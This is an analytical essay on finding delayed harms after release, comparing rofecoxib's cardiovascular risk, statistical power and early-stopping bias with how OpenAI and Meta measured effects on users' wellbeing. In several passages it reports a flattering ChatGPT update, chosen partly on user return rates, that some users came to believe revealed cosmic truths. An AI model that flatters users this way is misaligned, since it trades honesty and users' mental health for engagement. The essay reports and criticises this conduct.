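The trial's safety board recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That figure comes from applying the excess risk in APPROVe to all 80 million users. It is probably much too high, because people in APPROVe took the drug for 2.4 years on average, while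 many other users would have taken it only briefly for pain.

Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the added risk "became apparent" after 18 months, which suggested that shorter courses were safe. The table only weakly supports this. The confidence interval for the first 18 months includes a doubling of risk, so the early data are compatible with the same relative risk as in the trial as a whole. The gap between the groups also widened mostly because the event rate on placebo fell by 0.75 per 100 patients a year between the two periods, while the rate on rofecoxib rose by 0.38. Rofecoxib can't explain the fall in the placebo group, and because that group had only six events in the second period, chance is a plausible explanation.

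In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected its 2005 paper on rofecoxib (Vioxx). The investigators had said they would use the logarithm of time to test whether the relative risk changed over time, but they had used time itself. HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction on 2005 Vioxx Study* reports that the correction deleted a statement that event rates were similar in the first 18 months. It also quotes a letter from the cardiologist Steven Nissen, who saw the groups diverging within four to six months. Merck stood by the 18-month claim, according to Physician's First Watch (2006).

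Another weakness of the original analysis was that it counted events only until 14 days after a person's last dose. In the rofecoxib group, 32% stopped early, compared with 25% of the placebo group. Twenty-five people stopped taking rofecoxib because of high blood pressure, compared with 7 on placebo. If people who reacted badly to the drug were also the most likely to have a heart attack, the analysis stopped counting events in the people whose later outcomes would have been most informative.

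The investigators later tried to follow everyone for at least a year after treatment ended. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports a narrower group of events: heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes. There were 59 in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The hazard ratio was 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73) and changed little over time. The researchers consider this compatible with a risk that rises early and persists for a year after people stop taking the drug.

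Rofecoxib is therefore a less clear case of delayed harm than its reputation suggests. The risk may have grown with time, or it may have been there from the first months but caused too few events to be noticed. The difference in heart attacks in VIGOR, which had a typical follow-up of nine months, favours the second explanation, although those patients took a double dose.

### How many people a trial needs

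The number of people needed to detect a rare harm follows from a standard formula. Write p₁ for the share of users harmed under the old version and p₂ for the share under the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 10,000 and a new version doubles that rate. Then p₁ = 0.0001, p₂ = 0.0002, and n is about 235,000.

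| Users harmed under the old version | People per group if the new version doubles the harm | People per group if it raises the harm by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 43,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 431,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 4.3 million |

To detect a doubling of a rare harm, a trial needs to be large enough to produce about 24 cases under the old version and 47 under the new one, however rare the harm is. APPROVe ended with 26 cases on placebo and 46 on rofecoxib, so it was just large and long enough to detect the problem. A trial half the size would probably have missed it.

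Most drug trials are too small to reach these numbers for harms as rare as 1 in 10,000, but a large chatbot company could reach them easily. Two groups of 235,000 would be about 0.06% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. But the company also has to know who was harmed, and a hospital admission does not appear in a chat log. If the company learns of only one case in ten, it needs ten times as many users.

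### What each kind of monitoring would have found

Regulators have long relied on voluntary reports from doctors, patients and companies who suspect that a drug has harmed someone. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, examined when the World Health Organization's collection of these reports would have shown a link between rofecoxib and heart attacks. The link crossed the usual statistical threshold in the last quarter of 2004, when Merck had already withdrawn the drug. The collection eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks linked to rofecoxib. About 93% of these heart attacks happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the risk became public.

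Heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis, so a doctor who sees one has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller. Voluntary reports are better at detecting unusual events that soon follow a dose, such as a severe rash.

In active surveillance, researchers search health records for events that occur more often among people taking a drug, without waiting for anyone to suspect it. Patadia and colleagues applied this to seven European databases covering 30 million people. By the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as common during rofecoxib use as without it. But their method did not correct for confounding, and people who take strong painkillers are older and sicker than people who don't. The ratio later settled at around 2, close to APPROVe's result, so the early figure may have overstated a real danger. The researchers also examined only a drug already known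 to be harmful, so their results don't show how many safe drugs the same search would have flagged.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried to deal with confounding in the records of British family doctors. In one analysis, they compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not. This analysis would have revealed a risk after the drug had been on the market for three years. In a second analysis, called a case-crossover, they checked whether each patient was more likely to be taking rofecoxib in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. Because this compares patients with themselves, fixed differences between people, such as genes or a long history of smoking, cannot distort the comparison.

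The case-crossover design would have revealed the risk after two years, with an estimated ratio of 3.9. But when more and more people are taking a new drug, anyone is more likely to be on it this quarter than last year, whether or not it harms them. This probably inflated the early estimate, since the estimate over the full period was 1.8. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also cite a Danish study in which a related method, corrected for such trends, would have detected the link with heart attacks after 18 months.

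The Danish researchers could do this because the country's national registers record prescriptions and hospital stays for the whole population. Elsewhere, hospitals and researchers build registries for one treatment or disease. They enroll patients and record an agreed set of outcomes for years. Researchers can use a registry to find late harms that nobody would think to report, but if everyone in it had the treatment, they must find a fair comparison group outside it.

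Totals for a whole population are weaker evidence. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on the market, closely following prescriptions for it and a similar drug. Stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not follow the same pattern. However, in 2000 cardiologists adopted a broader definition of a heart attack, based on more sensitive blood tests, and this change could have raised the count over the same period.

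| Method | Harms it detects best | When it pointed to rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Unusual events soon after use | Late 2004, after the withdrawal |
| Searches of health records and registers | Serious events that doctors reliably record | About 2000 to 2002, in later reconstructions |
| Follow-up of randomised groups | Any outcome the researchers measure in enough people | 2000 in VIGOR, 2004 in APPROVe |

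Only a comparison between randomised groups could show that rofecoxib caused the heart attacks, and VIGOR needed a better comparison to show this. Records could have shown years earlier that a better comparison was urgently needed.

### Counting distressed users at OpenAI

Voluntary reports also gave OpenAI one of its first warnings about ChatGPT. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

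Users could see the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, and their complaints led the company to withdraw it within days. Complaints would be much less useful if a chatbot made depression slightly more common, because few people would blame the chatbot, just as few doctors blamed a painkiller for a heart attack.

OpenAI has since begun to count the ChatGPT users who show signs of mental or emotional problems. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people fall into more than one group. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

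These figures help estimate how many people need a safer response. Like the reporters' list of nearly 50 crises, they lack a comparison group, so they do not show whether ChatGPT harms anyone. The 0.07% could include people whom ChatGPT made worse, people it helped and people it did not affect. Comparing it with the rate of psychosis in the general population would not show whether ChatGPT causes harm either, since its users differ from other people and a worrying message does not establish that someone has psychosis.

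The figure is also hard to track over time, because OpenAI keeps refining its definitions and tools and warns that later estimates may not be comparable. The count would be far more informative if the company gave two randomly chosen groups different versions of the model and applied the same tool to both at the same time.

Mistakes by the tool would make even that comparison harder. OpenAI acknowledges that finding enough of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of a harm from 1 to 2 users in 10,000, and a classifier catches 80% of the people harmed but also flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. The share of users flagged rises only from 0.108% to 0.116%. Detecting that difference takes about 2.75 million people per group, nearly twelve times as many as would be needed with perfect records.

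OpenAI also reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies by 65% in mental health conversations and by about 80% in conversations about emotional reliance. This is real progress, but the replies are a surrogate for what happens to the user. The measurement of replies is also uncertain, since the clinicians who judged them agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI has since said that recognising risk that emerges gradually over many messages is a difficult, long-term challenge.

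### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams, to monitor them after release by actively collecting and analysing data on their performance throughout their lives. The EU has amended the Act to postpone this duty from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

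The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths, generally within 15 days. But the duty applies only if the provider finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Most of the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib would not have met that test, because nobody could tell from a single patient that the drug was responsible. Under the wider monitoring duty, a provider could detect such a harm by comparing outcomes between groups, but the Act does not require this comparison. General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk category, although developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

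California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. New York requires operators to ensure that companion chatbots detect such users and refer them for help, but doesn't require an annual count. California's count will show whether operators are doing anything, but is a poor measure of harm. A chatbot that recognises more people in danger will make more referrals than one that misses them, but the number would also rise if the chatbot were driving people to despair.

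In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices, including those that use AI, must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Such reporting again depends on somebody suspecting the device. If AI leads a radiologist to overlook a tumour, the patient may not learn of the cancer for a year, and the hospital may never connect the late diagnosis to the AI. The FDA lets manufacturers agree with it in advance on how they will update an AI device, so they don't need a new authorisation for each of those changes. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to notice when performance deteriorates.

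In *Supporting Health AI for Impact*, Longhurst, a senior doctor at UC San Diego Health, argues that the FDA needs more power to demand data on patients' outcomes and to require surveillance after a device reaches the market. Longhurst also wants hospitals to have a legal duty to test and monitor AI locally. One example in the presentation shows why ordinary feedback from users is not enough. Emergency doctors who had AI to read chest X-rays mostly found it easy to use, and 20% said it had affected their decisions, but these answers don't show whether patients did better.

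### Randomising how hospitals introduce AI

Longhurst also cites COMPOSER, an AI system that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its introduction was associated with a 17% fall in deaths from sepsis. The researchers compared patients before and after the hospitals began using it, so other improvements in care over the same period might explain some of the fall.

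*Evaluating Translational AI* argues for randomised deployment in hospitals, which would remove this doubt. A hospital group that cannot install a system everywhere at once could draw lots to decide which sites get it first, then compare them with the sites still waiting over the same months. A comparison with last year's patients soon becomes misleading, because staff change how they work as they get used to an AI system and its developers keep updating it.

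A trial can be a manageable size when the outcome is common. If 10% of sepsis patients die, a trial needs about 4,500 patients in each group to detect a 17% reduction in deaths. It needs more if it randomizes whole hospitals instead of individual patients, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. Randomizing hospitals may still be better, since doctors who use AI for some patients may come to treat the others differently, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested.

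Randomised deployment would have been the surest way to catch a harm like rofecoxib's, provided that researchers counted heart attacks. It need not delay access much, since the sites that receive a system last often have to wait anyway. To find a harm that appears only after every site has the system, researchers would again need to search records or keep a holdout.

### Privacy and cost

Searches of medical records could have exposed rofecoxib's harm because the same databases held both prescriptions and heart attacks. No health system records who uses a chatbot or for how long. To search for psychiatric admissions among heavy users, researchers would have to link a company's chat accounts to medical records, and both are among the most sensitive data a person has. A leak could expose someone's diagnosis along with what they had told the chatbot about it.

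Companies could reduce this risk by asking users for consent and telling an independent research body only which group each person was in and how much they used the chatbot. The researchers could then look up hospital admissions without reading any conversations. People who consent may differ from those who refuse, but the comparison among participants would still be fair if users had been randomly assigned a version before being asked for consent, and if refusal was equally common in both groups and for the same reasons.

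The need for consent limits how many people a study can include, however. If 0.07% of users had a psychiatric emergency during the study, detecting a doubling would take about 34,000 consenting people in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many, but most others could not. Smaller companies would have to pool their results or rely on surveys, which can detect changes in common problems such as loneliness but will miss most rare ones.

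Scanning every conversation for signs of distress needs no medical records and lets the company respond immediately to a person in danger. But it subjects the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people to examination by software, though nearly all of them are in no danger. The scan also can't detect what happens after they close the app. A random sample would be less intrusive and often large enough to measure harm. A company has a stronger case for scanning everyone if it uses the results to help people during the conversation.

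Searching records without randomisation is cheaper than running a trial, but the methods that worked on rofecoxib are difficult to apply to chatbots. A case-crossover study might find that people used a chatbot more in the weeks before a breakdown, but the illness could have caused the extra use. Randomly staggering the release of new versions would help to distinguish these explanations, and a company that already runs A/B tests has most of what it needs to do this. The added expense would mainly come from tracking the groups and continuing follow-up after the product team has moved on to other work.

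## Why evaluations stop early: drug approvals, Meta's deactivation study and competition

A long follow-up can reveal problems with a product a company already sells, and the company usually decides whether to run one. Drug regulators have tried to address this problem. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious illness if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the company doesn't.

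### Confirmatory trials that come late

In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 278 drug applications that had received accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date.

Finished trials often fail to show that patients benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in *JAMA* in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43%). The FDA had nevertheless given 29 of the 46 regular approval, because it often accepts another surrogate, such as the time before a cancer grows, as confirmation of the first.

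A company that is already selling a drug has little reason to hurry, since a good result only lets it carry on and a bad one could end its sales. The Federation of American Scientists points out that manufacturers may have no incentive to show that their own surrogate fails. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), which argues for better surrogates, notes that cancer drugs typically stay on the market, and insurers keep paying for them, even after later studies find no gain in survival. Not every delay is the company's fault, since patients may not want to risk getting a placebo in a trial when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

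Eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how long the uncertainty can last. In 2016 the FDA approved it against the advice of its scientific staff and an advisory committee, because it slightly raised the level of a muscle protein. The agency later approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate. When the Federation published its memo, no completed study had confirmed that any of the four helped patients.

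Congress changed the rules in December 2022 in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

Starting the trial first is probably the most useful of these changes, because patients are easier to recruit before they can get the drug elsewhere. This worked well for the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in January 2023 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. By then, a large trial had already finished and found that the drug slowed mental decline by 27% over 18 months, so the FDA could give it full approval that July. It is too early to know whether the reform has made such cases more common.

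### What waiting costs

Congress and the FDA have kept accelerated approval because delaying a drug can also kill people. The FDA created it at the height of the AIDS epidemic, when patients could not wait years for trial results on survival.

Suppose a new drug will prevent 2,000 deaths a year if its surrogate is right and cause 500 a year if the surrogate is wrong. A trial that counts deaths takes three years. If p is the probability that the surrogate is right, approving the drug now instead of waiting for the trial saves, on average:

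lives saved = 3 × 2,000 × p − 3 × 500 × (1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above 20%, so even a doubtful surrogate can justify early approval. But if the company takes ten years to finish the trial, a harmful drug stays on sale for that long, and the second term becomes 10 × 500 × (1 − p). Early approval is then justified only if p is above 45%. The case for early approval therefore depends partly on how soon the confirmatory trial ends.

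Long trials also discourage companies from working on diseases that progress slowly. Companies apply for patents early, so each extra year of testing usually leaves one year less to sell the drug without competition. A 2015 study of private investment in cancer research, cited by the Institute for Progress, found that blood cancers attracted 112% more investment than solid tumours. Quick surrogates were the basis for 92% of approvals in blood cancers, compared with 53% in solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways that might attract investment, so the 112% can't all be attributed to shorter trials.

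Long trials can delay improvements to AI systems too. If OpenAI had tested GPT-5 for a year before releasing it, hundreds of millions of people would have spent that year with the more flattering GPT-4o. A company that required long trials of every change might also abandon projects whose benefits take longest to appear.

Approving drugs quickly also carries risks when the surrogate is weak. In 2021 the FDA approved another Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, because it cleared amyloid, although several large trials of other drugs had found that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow decline. Three of the FDA's advisers resigned. The drug's list price was $56,000 a year, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved trials. The manufacturer later withdrew the drug.

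Better surrogates would reduce the conflict between speed and safety, but no company has much reason to pay for validating one that its competitors could also use. In December 2025 the FDA qualified bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials, twelve years after researchers began the effort, even though the trials they needed already existed. Companies can still use older surrogates with much less evidence. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published analysis that pooled trials to check whether effects on the surrogate predicted effects on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong evidence.

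### Checking the results every day

An evaluation can also stop too early because somebody likes an interim result. Suppose a product team checks an A/B test every morning and stops it the first time the difference is statistically significant. At the usual 5% significance level, a change with no effect has a 5% chance of looking significant if the team checks once, and each further check raises the chance that it will look significant at least once.

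| Equally spaced checks | Chance that a useless change looks significant at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 14 | 22% |
| 50 | 32% |

The chance of a false alarm rises more slowly than it would with separate tests, because each check includes the data from earlier ones. About half of these false alarms are apparent improvements, so a team that checks daily for two weeks would release about 11% of its useless changes, compared with 2.5% if it checked only at the end. Having more users doesn't lower these rates, because the difference needed for significance shrinks along with the random differences.

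### Why early winners look too good

Stopping early also exaggerates the benefit of changes that do work. A team is most likely to stop when chance has pushed the measured effect above the true one, and it then records that inflated figure as its estimate.

Suppose a team checks a test after one week, when the estimated effect on daily return has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. A gain is significant if the estimate is at least 0.98 points.

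| True gain (points) | Chance of a significant gain after one week | Average estimate when it is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 85% | 1.64 |
| 1.0 | 52% | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 1.25 |

The estimates are much closer together than the true gains. If the team looked only at tests it had stopped after a week, it could barely distinguish a half-point gain from one three times as large.

Medical trials stopped early for benefit also tend to exaggerate that benefit. In a 2010 *JAMA* paper, Bassler and colleagues compared 91 such trials with 424 completed trials of the same questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones. If completed trials found that a treatment reduced deaths by 20%, the stopped trials would typically find a reduction of 43%. This comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because the completed trials tend to be those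 without a lucky start.

### Planned checks, independent boards and preregistration

Researchers can check a trial's results several times without raising the overall rate of false alarms if they plan for it. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common method, requires very strong evidence at the first check and less at each later one. With five checks, the p-value must be below about 0.000005 at the first, 0.008 at the third and 0.041 at the last. A treatment with no effect then has a 5% chance of appearing significant at any of the five checks. Some A/B testing software offers similar methods that allow any number of checks but produce wider confidence intervals.

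A stricter standard for stopping prevents false alarms, but the estimates that meet it can still be exaggerated. In the example above, suppose the true gain is 1.0 point and the team stops after a week only if the estimate exceeds 1.4 points. The team stops less often, 21% of the time, but when it does, its estimate averages 1.68 points. To measure the true gain, the team needs data from after the decision, which a holdout can provide.

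Drug trials also take the decision about when to stop away from people who want the drug to succeed. An independent board sees the results for each group while the trial is running, but the investigators and the company normally do not. The board can recommend stopping for harm, as the CAST board did. In an A/B test, the team that built the change can often watch the results itself.

Preregistration means publishing a trial's main outcome measure, length and stopping rules before any results come in. Researchers can still change the plan, but outsiders can see that they did. A company could get some of the benefit by filing its plans with an internal group that doesn't answer to the product team.

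These methods protect against chance and wishful thinking, but a company can follow all of them and still miss a delayed harm.

### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, codenamed Project Mercury, on how Facebook and Instagram affect their users. We know about it from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. The lawyers quote internal documents selected to support their case.

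The researchers planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using both services for a month and to compare them with people who carried on as usual. They would measure wellbeing, daily social contact, news consumption and political polarisation. They would work with the research firm Nielsen to combine surveys with records from the apps and from people's phones. They considered the design much better than those in published research.

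In the study's pilot, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Meta then ended the project before the full experiment.

The plaintiffs argue that Meta buried a result it didn't like. According to their brief, Meta attributed the participants' answers to "the existing media narrative around the company". Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, questioned whether that could explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if Meta withheld bad results and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes. Reuters reported the allegation in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025).

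Legal Reader quotes a different explanation from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone. People who believe that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better after they quit simply because they expect to. Stone said that Meta had designed the study to overcome such expectations and had run the pilot to see whether its methods worked. "Unfortunately, they did not," he said, and so the study ended.

Such expectations are a serious problem for any deactivation experiment. Self-reported feelings over a week, in a year of hostile news coverage, are especially vulnerable to them. But this was a reason to improve the experiment. The researchers could have asked participants beforehand what they expected and checked whether the effect appeared mainly in those who expected to feel better. They could also have had the control group quit for a shorter time, as Zhao and colleagues later did in their experiment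 on giving up AI assistants.

Academics and Meta researchers used that second method in two large experiments before the US election of November 2020. People who gave up Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on a measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who gave it up for only the first week. For Instagram the difference was 0.041. The average effects were very small but in the same direction as those in Mercury's pilot. The experiments also show that Meta could take part in a deactivation study that partly dealt with the problem.

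The documents show that the pilot's results were unfavourable to Meta and that the project then ended, but it is an inference that the results caused the project to end. This inference would be easier to judge if we knew whether Meta had written down, before the pilot, what result would show that its methods had failed. Stone's account would be convincing if Meta had done so and the pilot produced such a result. The plaintiffs' account would be more likely if somebody chose the standard for failure after seeing the results.

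The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to the US Senate. In December 2020 senators asked whether Meta could tell if more use by teenage girls was correlated with more signs of depression or anxiety, and Meta answered "No". The pilot alone does not contradict this, since it measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook, not how teenage girls fared. The plaintiffs also cite more relevant evidence, including an internal survey from 2019 in which one in five teenagers said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. The survey does not show a correlation between use and depression either, but it makes an unqualified "No" a poor account of what Meta had learned.

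### What the lawsuits have settled

Courts have since heard several cases about whether Meta's products harm young people. In 2026, a trial in Los Angeles ended with Meta and Google held liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The award was $6 million, according to Fortune (2026). In August, a New Mexico case produced a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta, EPIC reports.

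The largest case, brought by state governments, went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental wellbeing. On August 26 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta also settled with Breathitt County, the first school district named on the brief that describes Mercury. The plaintiffs' lawyers told Bloomberg Law that about 1,200 districts were still pursuing claims (*Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*).

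None of this establishes why Mercury ended. A settlement avoids a ruling on the disputed facts, and the Los Angeles case concerned the harm to one person.

The states' settlement requires Meta to limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and to block their access to both from midnight to 6 a.m. by default. An independent auditor will have access to the company's data, systems and staff and will publish summaries of its findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). This is a stronger outside check than most technology companies face, but the auditor's task is to verify that Meta complies, not whether teenagers become happier or sleep better. Meta could help measure those effects by introducing the limits for randomly chosen groups at different times.

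The settlement also shows how competition affects a company's willingness to accept limits. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) explains that Meta will withhold about $5.3 billion of the payment until Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks. Calvert notes that this would reduce any disadvantage to Meta of being the only large platform with such limits. The condition also saves Meta a lot of money if its rivals refuse, so it does not prove that Meta mainly feared losing teenagers to them.

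### Competition among AI companies

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues objected in early 2023 when OpenAI began to track usage by the hour, day, week and month. They were used to judging their work by how impressive the technology was. By April 2025, when OpenAI chose the flattering version HH, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure.

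In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. According to four employees who could see it, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

This is direct evidence that competition led OpenAI to push for more use. The reporters do not describe anyone cutting short a safety test or dropping a study of wellbeing. But a target due in less than three months gives staff a reason to favour changes that raise daily use quickly. If one of those changes made people lonelier after six months, the team would have met its target months before anyone knew.

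An AI model may also be replaced before a long study of it finishes. OpenAI replaced GG in less than five months, so a six-month study of it would have reported on a model that was no longer the default. The results could still have been useful, because successive models share traits. Kirk and colleagues' experiment on warmth, for instance, applies to any chatbot that is similarly warm.

Companies also object that a long test keeps a better product from users. This is a good argument against delaying a release for everyone, but a weak one against a small holdout. To detect a difference in loneliness of 0.05 standard deviations, with the usual 80% chance of success, researchers need about 6,300 survey answers from each group:

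n = 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 6,300

If one person in five answers, the company must keep about 31,000 people on the old version, or 0.004% of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025. Even if the new version produced the full 5% increase the memo called for, OpenAI would gain at most about 1,600 fewer daily users by holding it back from this group. Running the old model and finding staff to follow the groups are bigger burdens.

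Participants at the platform workshop described a habit of ending tests that show large early effects, and this habit makes all this worse. Those results are the most likely to be partly due to luck or novelty, and stopping early means there is no later data to correct them. If only changes with moderate effects get a long test, the company also can't learn whether a very large early gain in daily use predicts a lasting benefit or something like HH.

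### When stopping early is right

A company should stop a test quickly when users appear to be suffering serious harm, even with less evidence than it would require of a benefit. Withdrawing a harmless update by mistake deprives users of a small improvement for a few weeks, whereas some of the damage from keeping a harmful one may be permanent. OpenAI was therefore right to withdraw HH without waiting for controlled evidence that it hurt anyone.

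Stopping a trial early for benefit is justified when it has measured the true outcome and met a standard set in advance. If a drug is clearly preventing deaths, continuing to give half the patients a placebo would be wrong. The argument for stopping is much weaker when only a surrogate has improved, because nobody yet knows whether the control group is missing a real benefit.

Abandoning a test also makes sense when it cannot produce a valid result, for example because a software fault gave some of the control group the new version. If possible, whoever decides this should not know which version is ahead. Otherwise they may look harder for faults in tests whose results they dislike.

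For most changes to a chatbot, a company can decide to release without deciding to stop measuring. If it sees a convincing gain after two weeks, it can release the new version and keep a holdout until a date it chose before the test began.
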